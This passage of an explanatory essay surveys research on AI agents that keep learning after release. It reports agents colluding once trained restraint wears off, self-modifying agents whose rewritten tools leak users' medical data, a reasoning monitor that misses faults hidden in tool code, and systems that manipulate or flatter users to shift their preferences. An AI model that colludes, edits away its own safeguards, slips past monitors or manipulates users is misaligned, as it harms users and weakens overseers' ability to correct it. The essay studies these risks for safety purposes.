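The paper's other experiments involve groups, and one comes closer to a change in priorities. Eight agents repeatedly choose whether to collude. If enough do, each colluder's capital grows by 20%; otherwise each loses 20%. Agents that abstain keep what they have. With a threshold of four, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7% in the GRPO version. But when the threshold was low, early successes led more agents to join, and the trained restraint wore off. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures drove the rate down,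 often to nearly zero.

Here the agents did move towards higher rewards and away from what their training had favoured. But the written reasoning of several agents in one run suggests that they first abstained because they were unsure whether others would join. That doubt disappeared after five of the eight had colluded successfully, and by the third round all eight were colluding. The agents may have held back more because they thought collusion might fail than because they were averse to it.

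Training also held up better against experience in a third experiment, where agents with opposing roles bargained over a number. A DPO-trained model rarely abandoned its role over six rounds, while its untrained counterpart did so increasingly often.

### When an agent rewrites its own instructions

When an agent saves changes to itself, a shortcut that was useful in one situation can do harm in another. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a personal assistant that has access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The benchmark contains 48 sequences of tasks. In the first part of each sequence, the agent receives feedback and may change its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills, but only one of these. The researchers then switch learning off and give the agent new tasks that test safety. A copy of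 the agent that never changed itself takes the same tests.

An agent preparing for a medical appointment may need to combine calendar entries, emails and insurance records. If it adopts combining these sources as a general rule, it may later reveal medical details when replying to an employer. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only on request, when it should have done so by default.

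Across three models, the agents that changed themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. But they failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanged copies failed none.

The unchanged agents had zero failures because the researchers selected safety tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then revised them to find cases where only the changed agent failed. Across all versions of the tests tried during this search, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This gap of eight percentage points is a fairer comparison, although the search still favoured tests that the changed agents would fail. The benchmark is convincing evidence that ordinary feedback can lead to harmful changes, but it cannot measure how often this happens to real users.

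Changes to tools and skills were the riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and looks for unresolved risks. In tests on one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. Monitors may also become less useful over time, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

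### Learning to ask, then learning not to

SEABench tests what happens when an agent applies a lesson too broadly. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep one lesson while learning the next. The study ran one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on four streams of tasks that changed every 50 tasks without warning. After each task, the agent received immediate, correct feedback on whether it had succeeded.

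The next table shows results for three self-improvement methods, in percentage points relative to the original agent and averaged over the four streams. The losses combine worse performance on tasks the agent had not yet reached with forgetting of earlier ones.

| Method | What it changes | Gain on tasks just practised | Loss on other tasks | Overall gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A shared section of the system prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
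| ReasoningBank | A store of lessons, from which it retrieves the most similar one | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | The prompt, memory, skills and control code | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The clearest failure occurred when two kinds of task looked alike. In some tasks, users left out necessary information and the agent had to ask for it, while in others they supplied everything and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. On the longest stream, the original agent asked in about 5% of the incomplete tasks. After practising on them, the Meta-Harness agent asked in 60.8%. It then practised on complete tasks and replaced its rule about asking with an instruction to act immediately. When tested again on incomplete tasks, it asked in only 8.5% and had lost most of its gain in accuracy.

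The correct response to an incomplete request never changed, so this was virtual drift. The agent treated it as real drift and unlearned a correct rule, when it only needed to learn when the rule applied. Cursor had to balance the same two errors in Composer's reward, but here the reward was correct and the problem was how the agent stored what it had learned.

Keeping lessons separate helped only when the tasks looked different. ReasoningBank showed no forgetting across three unrelated domains. But by a standard measure of textual similarity, incomplete requests were as close to complete requests as to one another. By the end, the agent retrieved a lesson from the complete tasks on 52% of the incomplete ones. No similarity threshold could have separated the two kinds of request, because the relevant difference was the information missing from the incomplete ones.

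Lessons can also hurt an agent's performance on tasks it has not yet encountered. After 100 database tasks, GEPA's prompt instructed the agent to explore and verify things for itself. On incomplete requests, the agent with this prompt was 6.8 points less accurate than the original agent, because it looked for the missing information instead of asking for it.

### How learning in deployment might change goals

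These experiments mostly show changes in agents' habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that learning after release could also change an agent's goals and values, and describes three ways this might happen.

One route is uncurated training. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a released agent learns from whatever work people give it, and some of that work rewards the wrong things. The essay compares this to employees who become less honest about their time because they are rewarded for billable hours. There is some evidence for this route. SEABench shows that ordinary requests for speed or completeness can erode an agent's safeguards, and Composer learned to exploit its reward. Neither result shows an agent pursuing a new goal across many kinds of work.

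An agent might also change its values by reflecting on them. It might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, and resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. Or it might replace many specific values with one simple principle, much as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. If the agent can save its conclusion, the change outlasts the conversation. This is a forecast, supported mainly by analogy with human philosophers. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether reflection will have this effect. Reflection might not, because an agent can reconsider how to reach a goal without questioning the goal itself, and developers may train agents not to question their instructions. The essay replies that agents have to evaluate subgoals anyway, and that some developers encourage reflection on values.

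Values could also spread between instances of a model through shared memory or shared weight updates. An instance that wanted to influence the future would have a reason to pass its values on, so values that include this aim might spread more than others. Deliberate transmission of goals through shared memory remains a prediction, with only indirect evidence so far. Some chatbot personas have led users to post text that recreates the persona in other chats. Inherited goal drift and the collusion game show that behaviour can pass from one agent to another through a shared record.

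The essay's main remedy is to make updates bounded, so that an agent cannot move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and readable, so that people or monitoring software can inspect what it has learned. Plain-text memories would give monitors something new to check, but they are easy to copy, which could help unwanted values spread.

Readable updates make faults easier to find and remove, but don't prevent them. The agents in SEABench and in Chen and colleagues' tests stored their lessons as text and code, and still developed unsafe or contradictory rules. Bounding updates is also difficult because a small edit can have a large effect. For example, changing "ask if information is missing" to "act immediately" reverses the behaviour. A useful bound would have to limit changes in what the agent does, which requires testing the agent again.

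For agents whose weights change, the essay also proposes repeated *character training*, which aims to give a model stable values and personality. Developers could add a small amount before each daily release. This might counteract gradual changes, but nobody has shown that it would over months of learning. The mathematics experiment gives some reason for doubt, since a few easy examples weakened a trained preference for using a tool. But that experiment used narrow training on a small model, and broader character training may last longer. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's argument about repeated modification also applies if developers check an agent's character with the same imperfect test every day.

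According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unbounded, unreadable updates, but pressure to do so is expected if open models have such updates and perform much better, or if difficult research requires changes to the weights. The essay also describes possible benefits. Developers could correct a misgeneralization soon after finding it, and an agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better.

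### Why an evaluation expires

A safety evaluation describes a system as it was when tested, but a system that keeps learning soon changes. The keynote abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* makes a similar point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single, unchanging model.

Oxford AIGI illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights from users' reactions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it learns about software vulnerabilities from legitimate security researchers. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually satisfied if it then helps them. Although nobody has attacked the assistant, its original evaluation now understates what it can do and overstates how often it refuses.

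User feedback would make this change hard to correct. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 users who object to a refusal have a good reason and the other 50 want to attack somebody. If the assistant helps all 1,000, they may all be satisfied, including the 50 it should have refused, and the people harmed by the attacks would not be among the users giving feedback.

Until now, developers could apply safety training near the end of training, so that little came afterwards to undo it. Learning after release also removes this advantage, because months of experience follow the safety training. Evaluators could give a test copy an artificial memory of similar size, but it would be difficult to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

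The Oxford AIGI essay suggests requiring developers to log what a system learns, keep the system within a measurable distance of the tested version, and evaluate it again if it goes further. This proposal resembles the pre-approved plans for medical devices, but it limits the size of the changes instead of listing them. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI thought continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for frontier models. Two months later, Cursor described its five-hour retraining loop for Composer.

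### What evaluating a trajectory would measure

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system's behaviour develops with experience. They call what a system can do and tends to do its *behavioural profile*, and they call the way this profile changes as the system learns its *trajectory*.

The Meta-Harness agent rarely asked for missing information at the start or at the end, so testing it only at those two points would have suggested that little had changed. Testing it throughout would have shown that it could learn to ask and that a particular kind of work would erase that behaviour.

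To find such paths before release, evaluators would run copies of the system in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment with simulated users and tasks. At regular intervals they would pause learning, measure the profile and then resume learning. They would vary the task order, the feedback and the users, some of whom would try to manipulate the system. The results would show which profiles the system can reach and how likely each one is.

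After release, a *predictive monitor* would use these results to forecast how a particular copy will develop. For example, it might estimate a 20% chance that an assistant will start sharing private information within 100 sessions, which would give the operator time to pause learning or restore an earlier state. Nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work for language-model agents.

Evaluations of agents that learn from their own experience may fail for two reasons that Pacchiardi and colleagues take from the study of dynamical systems. A system can be *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in its experience lead to very different behaviour later, as with the weather. It can also have several *attractors*, stable patterns of behaviour that it settles into depending on where it starts, and an evaluator who sees one learns nothing about the others.

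The collusion game illustrates the second problem. Suppose that each of the eight agents independently colludes in the first round with probability 0.357, the initial rate after GRPO training, and that the group settles into collusion only if at least four do. The chance of that is about 31%. An evaluator who ran one simulation would miss the collusion 69% of the time, and one who ran ten would miss it about 2.5% of the time. A personal assistant could have a far larger number of stable patterns, some of which might appear only after months with an unusual user.

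Developers could make the task easier by choosing learning methods in which small differences shrink over time, or by adding circuit-breakers that stop learning when behaviour changes too quickly. Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that existing ways of evaluating online learning are not enough for these agents. Traditional online learning systems have well-defined tasks, so evaluators can test them thoroughly after every update. A general-purpose agent has too many possible tasks for that, and each user's copy may learn something different. They therefore recommend combining trajectory tests with broad monitoring of systems in use, much as regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a drug.

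## Tracking human values that change

In most of the earlier cases, the situations or the system changed while people wanted the same thing throughout. Sometimes people's wishes change instead, and even a system that learned exactly the right goal has to keep updating it. This is already hard, and it becomes harder when the system itself influences what people want.

### How far behind a tracker falls

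Suppose the scheduling assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of the share of meetings a user wants to hold by video. The user's true preference is $V$. The assistant closes a fraction $k$ of the gap per month, while the preference rises at a steady speed $v$. The gap $e = V - M$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{de}{dt} = v - k\,e$$

The gap grows until $ke$ equals $v$, then stays at $v/k$. If the preference rises by 2 percentage points a month, an assistant with $k = 0.1$ ends up 20 points behind, which means it is acting on the preference the user had ten months ago. An assistant with $k = 0.5$ ends up 4 points behind, a lag of two months.

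A larger $k$ would help, but it also lets through more of the noise in each month's evidence about a preference. For example, a user may choose video calls for a few weeks because of a broken leg. If each month's evidence misses the true preference by a random error with standard deviation $s$, this noise adds an error with standard deviation $s\sqrt{k/(2-k)}$ to the estimate of a tracker that updates monthly. Most of the errors cancel in a slow tracker because it averages over many months, whereas the fast one puts half its weight on the latest month. With $s = 15$ points, the two assistants compare as follows.

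| $k$ | Lag | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 20.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 9.5 |

The best setting here is about 0.36, with a typical error of 9 points. But if the preference rose by only 0.2 points a month, the slow assistant would be off by 4 points and the fast one by almost 9. The right speed depends on how fast people are changing, which the designer usually doesn't know.

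### An assistant that holds its user back

The simple tracker has no effect on the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, drops that assumption. Its model has three moving parts. $V$ is now the user's values, $M$ is the assistant's model of them, and $E$ is the set of values that would serve the user best in current social conditions. In the version with one user and one assistant, they evolve as

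$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = k(V - M)$$

The assistant learns about the user at rate $k$, as before. The user learns from experience at rate $w$, and the assistant pulls the user towards its own picture of them with strength $\alpha$. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", though it notes that the term is unusual and that "influence" would also work. The idea is that people trust an assistant that reflects their values well, and that its picture of those values is always somewhat out of date.

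If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, everything eventually moves at that speed. The assistant is a simple tracker of the user, so it stays $v/k$ behind. It therefore drags the user back with force $\alpha v/k$. To keep moving at speed $v$ despite that drag, the user has to be far enough behind $E$ that $w(E-V) = v + \alpha v/k$, which gives

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{k}\right)$$

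The next table uses the paper's default learning rates, $w = 0.05$ and $k = 0.1$, with a speed of 0.002 per step.

| Influence $\alpha$ | User behind $E$ | Assistant behind $E$ | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The last column is worrying because a developer who checks how well the assistant models its user finds the same small error in every row, while the assistant and user both fall further behind the world. In the model, people also use that small error to decide how much to use the assistant, so they keep trusting it, which the paper calls a "trust trap".

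The paper proves that total error always rises with $\alpha$, so any fixed positive level of influence adds error. Faster learning reduces this effect. At $\alpha = 0.5$, raising $k$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the user's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. The simulations use random drift, which adds variance on top of the lag. After sudden shocks, recovery took much longer when influence was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

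If institutions also adapt to what people currently value, the lag slows social change. Suppose institutions move towards the population's average at 0.05, the same rate at which users learn. Without any influence from assistants, conditions then change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. They change at a third of that speed when $\alpha = 0.1$ and a seventh when $\alpha = 0.5$.

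The result may be weak evidence about real assistants, because its direction follows almost directly from two assumptions. The first is that the assistant can only pull people towards their past, which excludes assistants that give users fresh information. The second is that $E$ is defined as where people's values ought to go. The paper acknowledges that it can't tell adaptive drift from harmful drift, and that a strong anchor might protect people if, say, their society were abandoning human rights. Its proposed remedy has the same weakness. It reduces $\alpha$ whenever the user is far from $E$, but nobody can observe $E$, so a real system would need a proxy.

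### Giving older preferences less weight

Preference data gathered over several years may include comparisons that people would now judge differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from the previous section that trains a model to favour one answer over another, treats every comparison alike. The outdated comparisons therefore look like labelling errors, and there may be many of them.

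Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a non-stationary version, NS-DPO, that discounts each comparison by its age. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is when somebody made comparison $i$, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity $h_i$ measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than a reference model does, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the latest comparisons have a weight of 1 and those from 50 steps earlier have a weight of 0.08. Taking an average with these weights would give the simple tracker with $k = 1-\gamma$.

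Suppose preferences flip at step 81 of 100. Only the last 20% of the data reflect current preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting older data with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives that 20% about 65% of the weight.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on the language model Llama 2 with artificial drift. In one test, answers to survey questions shifted gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Telling the model the date of each comparison hardly helped. In tests with a sudden change, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent. With no drift at all, it matched ordinary DPO.

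The method needs an assumed rate of change. In the theory, the designer knows an upper limit $B$ on the total drift over the $T$ steps and sets

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the preference model. With $d = 8$, $T = 100$ and $B = 2$, that gives 0.95. If the true limit were 8, the right value would be 0.90, so a fourfold mistake about drift only doubles the discount rate $1-\gamma$.

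In a synthetic test where preferences changed between steps 33 and 67 and then stayed fixed, accuracy remained above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. Above 0.97 the method began to behave like ordinary DPO, as expected, since at 0.99 less than half the weight falls on the period after the change. Lower values made training slower because only the last few steps of data contributed much.

That test favored small values of $\gamma$, though, because preferences had been stable for 34 steps by the end and each step supplied 20 new comparisons. With sparse or noisy data, heavy discounting would reduce accuracy more. If preferences kept moving at a constant speed, $B$ would grow with $T$, and the guaranteed error would stop shrinking no matter how much data arrived, which is the same effect as the lag $v/k$ above.

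The discount also reduces the weight of answers that are still right, as gradual forgetting does on data streams. If comparisons about refusing to explain how to make a poison were collected only at the first of 100 steps, they keep 0.6% of their original weight by the last step at $\gamma = 0.95$.

### Penalizing departures from approved behaviour

The continual-alignment objective in *Beyond Static Models* deals with that problem by holding on to old behaviour instead of old data. In full, it is

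$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{earlier}}) - \mu\,\mathcal{M}$$

The first two terms, carried over from the first section, weigh current preferences against keeping the model $\pi_\theta$ close to its earlier approved versions. The optional third term rewards use of a memory of past preferences. LifeAlign, one of the surveyed methods, builds such a memory, while COPR and CPPO mainly limit how far new training can move the model.

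A one-number version shows how the penalty relates to the tracker. Let the current preference be $c$ and the earlier behaviour $o$, and choose the behaviour $x$ that minimizes $(x-c)^2 + \lambda(x-o)^2$. The answer is

$$x = \frac{c + \lambda o}{1+\lambda}$$

so each update closes a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the gap. With $\lambda = 4$, that is a tracker with $k = 0.2$. If preferences move 2 points between updates, the model is 10 points behind just before each one.

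Both methods therefore have a setting for how fast the model adapts, but they differ where new data are missing. Under NS-DPO, the old evidence about poison loses weight relative to all the other data. Under the penalty, the model keeps refusing because no new data push it to change. However, it also keeps habits that people would now reject but have not yet complained about.

The survey distinguishes *alignment forgetting*, where a model loses behaviour that is still right, from *alignment conflict*, where two applicable norms require different behaviour. It finds that existing methods mostly address forgetting. To resolve a conflict, somebody has to decide which norm takes priority, and tuning $\lambda$ cannot replace that decision. One direction the survey considers promising is to store safety constraints in frozen layers and update helpfulness in small add-on modules. The designers would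 have to sort norms into these two groups beforehand.

### When the system changes what people want

All these methods treat the latest preference as the target, which stops being safe once the system can influence it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the standard formal treatment. Their model, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, adds one ingredient to ordinary reinforcement learning. Besides the state of the world $s$, it includes the person's cognitive state $\theta$, meaning anything that affects how they judge events, such as their tastes, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both:

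$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same event can then earn different rewards, $R_\theta$ and $R_{\theta'}$, depending on which version of the person judges it.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown a theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown the next at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Suppose the run lasts ten steps and doing nothing always earns 0.

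| Whose judgement counts | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | 800 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

The system does best on two of the three objectives by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that real training methods resemble these objectives. Recommenders that maximize clicks over time use a person's preferences at each moment. Training on human ratings of finished answers is closer to using the person's preferences at the end, and it rewards whatever wins the rater over, including flattery like that of the GPT-4o update.

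Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, that objective has the system keep him one, and even pull him back if he recovers. Regular retraining may not help, because the new data come from a man who wants more conspiracy theories. Ignoring later preferences also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but will hate it if he becomes one. Serving his initial wish means persuading him to take up a life that he then rates at −10 at every step.

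Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. The next table covers the five most relevant here.

| Objective | How it can reward influence | How it can block legitimate change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Pushes Derek into a life he will hate | Holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Current preferences at each moment | Converting Bob pays off from the third step | Discourages changes that make people harder to please |
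| Final preferences | Allows any influence that ends in approval | Discourages raising a person's standards |
| Preferences the person would have had without the system | Can still push Derek towards poetry | Gives no credit for growth the system makes possible |
| Every possible version of the person must do at least as well as under inaction | Allows only influence that no version objects to | Often leaves inaction as the only permitted choice |

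Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to change Bob's values to win his later approval, but it will still serve clickbait because it ignores the loss of trust that follows.

The deepest difficulty is that the rewards don't determine what the system should do. If the conspiracies are replaced with difficult music that Bob dislikes at first and then comes to love, the rewards can be identical, yet most people would now want the system to go ahead. No objective defined on the rewards alone can be right in both cases, so somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help each other without a theory of which self's preferences count.

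### Limiting influence without choosing one self

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on what people want is unavoidable and often good, so designers should govern it. Few people object when teachers and therapists change what others want. In Kanwal and Tran's account, which draws on a large psychological literature, preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and people form them partly by interacting with things.

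Their system maximizes an estimate of a person's well-being over a whole stretch of life, subject to five constraints:

- It must not set the person's layers of preference against each other.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- Preferences must stay within some distance of where a baseline would have taken them.
- Factual errors that shape preferences must not grow.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

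This handles Bob's case better than any single objective in the tables. The second constraint alone fails because the converted Bob endorses everything. The fourth catches the problem if the conspiracy theories are false, and it would allow the difficult music.

The third is the most mathematical and shows how much remains open. For a policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi_0$, let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between the preferences a person would be expected to have under each. Kanwal and Tran require

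$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B_{\text{inf}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t$$

If the influence budget $B_{\text{inf}}$ is 60 points, an assistant that shifts a user's preference by 5 points and leaves it there uses up the budget in twelve months, even if it does nothing more. A shift of 20 points that lasts only two months uses less of it. As written, the sum penalizes lasting change more than large temporary change, which is an odd way to treat education. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but it limits the distance, so a jump of $\delta_{\max}$ in one step would satisfy it.

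A designer could fix these details, but the baseline is a harder problem. For a tutoring program, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of no tutor. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. They leave the baseline, the tolerances and the distance measure open, so the framework moves the value judgement that Carroll and colleagues identified into those choices. This has some value because it makes the judgement easier to see and argue about.

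### Constraints that do not follow preferences

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Kazeev and Phan would keep some things out of this process. In their scheme, an AI system pursues competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Preferences could govern language, manners and the many trade-offs that respect those limits, but could not change the limits themselves.

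Kazeev and Phan's central argument is that people say they want accurate and honest AI but often reward agreement in the moment, as they did with GPT-4o. A system that follows these reactions will drift from the wishes people would state on reflection. Kazeev and Phan want to measure each limit, such as accuracy or honesty, against something other than approval. Forecasting scores could measure accuracy, and comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities could measure honesty.

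Making honesty a constraint matters because, if it were one term in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in another term would justify a lie. For example, a health assistant might find that patients take a drug more reliably when it exaggerates the benefits, and the results would seem to justify the lie. A constraint forbids the exaggeration however large the gain, although the assistant may still choose what to emphasize, as a tactful doctor does.

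A rule such as "don't assert what you believe is false" is attractive when goals drift because it can stay fixed while the correct answers change. New medical evidence, for example, changes what the assistant tells people without anyone rewriting its objective. The rule also gives the system no reward for persuading people to accept lower standards.

However, the limits are less fixed than they first appear. Kazeev and Phan admit that absolute honesty is unworkable, since customers would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch. They instead set a standard of honesty higher than society's, which they hope to tighten over time. Because laws also change and some are unjust, they take lawfulness to mean mainly not helping people commit bribery or forgery or evade the courts. Where a government compels false statements, they accept that a developer has to obey or leave the market.

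Critics of fixed limits ask who chose them. Kazeev and Phan discuss letting everyone affected negotiate the standards instead, but they worry that parties with bad values would write those values in. Fixed limits may also make subcultures more alike. When developers of the DeepMind model added a fixed set of values that pulled on all users, differences between subcultures shrank even if people hardly influenced each other. A short list of prohibitions should reduce these differences less than a full set of values would. I think this is the best reason to keep the list short, though somebody would still have to judge most changes in preference.

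### Who may declare that a goal has changed

A sincere statement from the user isn't always enough evidence, since the converted Bob would sound sincere in any interview. A change in behaviour isn't enough either, because behaviour is noisy. With the monthly error of 15 points from the first example, it takes about nine months of data for a real shift of 10 points to reach twice the standard error, even if the old level is known exactly.

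Comparing users with similar people who don't use the system helps to show what caused a change in preferences. Suppose users' preference for video calls rises by 12 points in a year, while similar non-users' rises by 9. Most of the change probably had other causes, and the assistant may have caused about 3 points of it. The non-users' change roughly approximates how users' preferences would have changed without the system. This estimate gets less reliable as a product spreads, because users influence their non-user friends, and few people are left to compare with once nearly everyone has an assistant.

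Evidence of what caused a change in values doesn't show that the change is legitimate. Who gets to decide that should probably depend on who bears the consequences. Users can speak for their own meeting preferences. An employer can ban a software library regardless of what its programmers prefer, and a medical manufacturer has to go back to the regulator for a new intended use. A developer has a conflict of interest when users' supposed new preference is for more of its product, so its own engagement figures should be treated as weak evidence.

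The system itself is the worst candidate for deciding whether to update the goal. It can report that a preference seems to have changed and ask about it, but if it also made the decision, every route to influence described above would lead to a new official goal. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues for a similar separation in agents that keep adapting after release. Adaptation may change what the agent attempts, but permissions and hard constraints stay outside the part that adapts. A small simulation in the paper illustrates the need for this separation, though the full architecture remains untested. The simulated controllers survived longer near food, and in one world they evolved a constant backward push that exploited the physics instead of learning to steer by their sensors.

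People can also settle part of the question in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks for fast food. Kanwal and Tran cite extensive evidence that people plan patiently and then reverse themselves as the moment of choice approaches, so her second request could be a craving or a change of mind. She could have agreed on a procedure at the start, such as lifting the restriction if she asks twice, a week apart. That would filter out most cravings without requiring the assistant to judge her diet. The procedure would fail if the assistant spent the week soothing her worries about her health, as an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns to do in Carroll and colleagues' example. The waiting period therefore works only if there is also a limit on what the assistant may say to her during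 that week.
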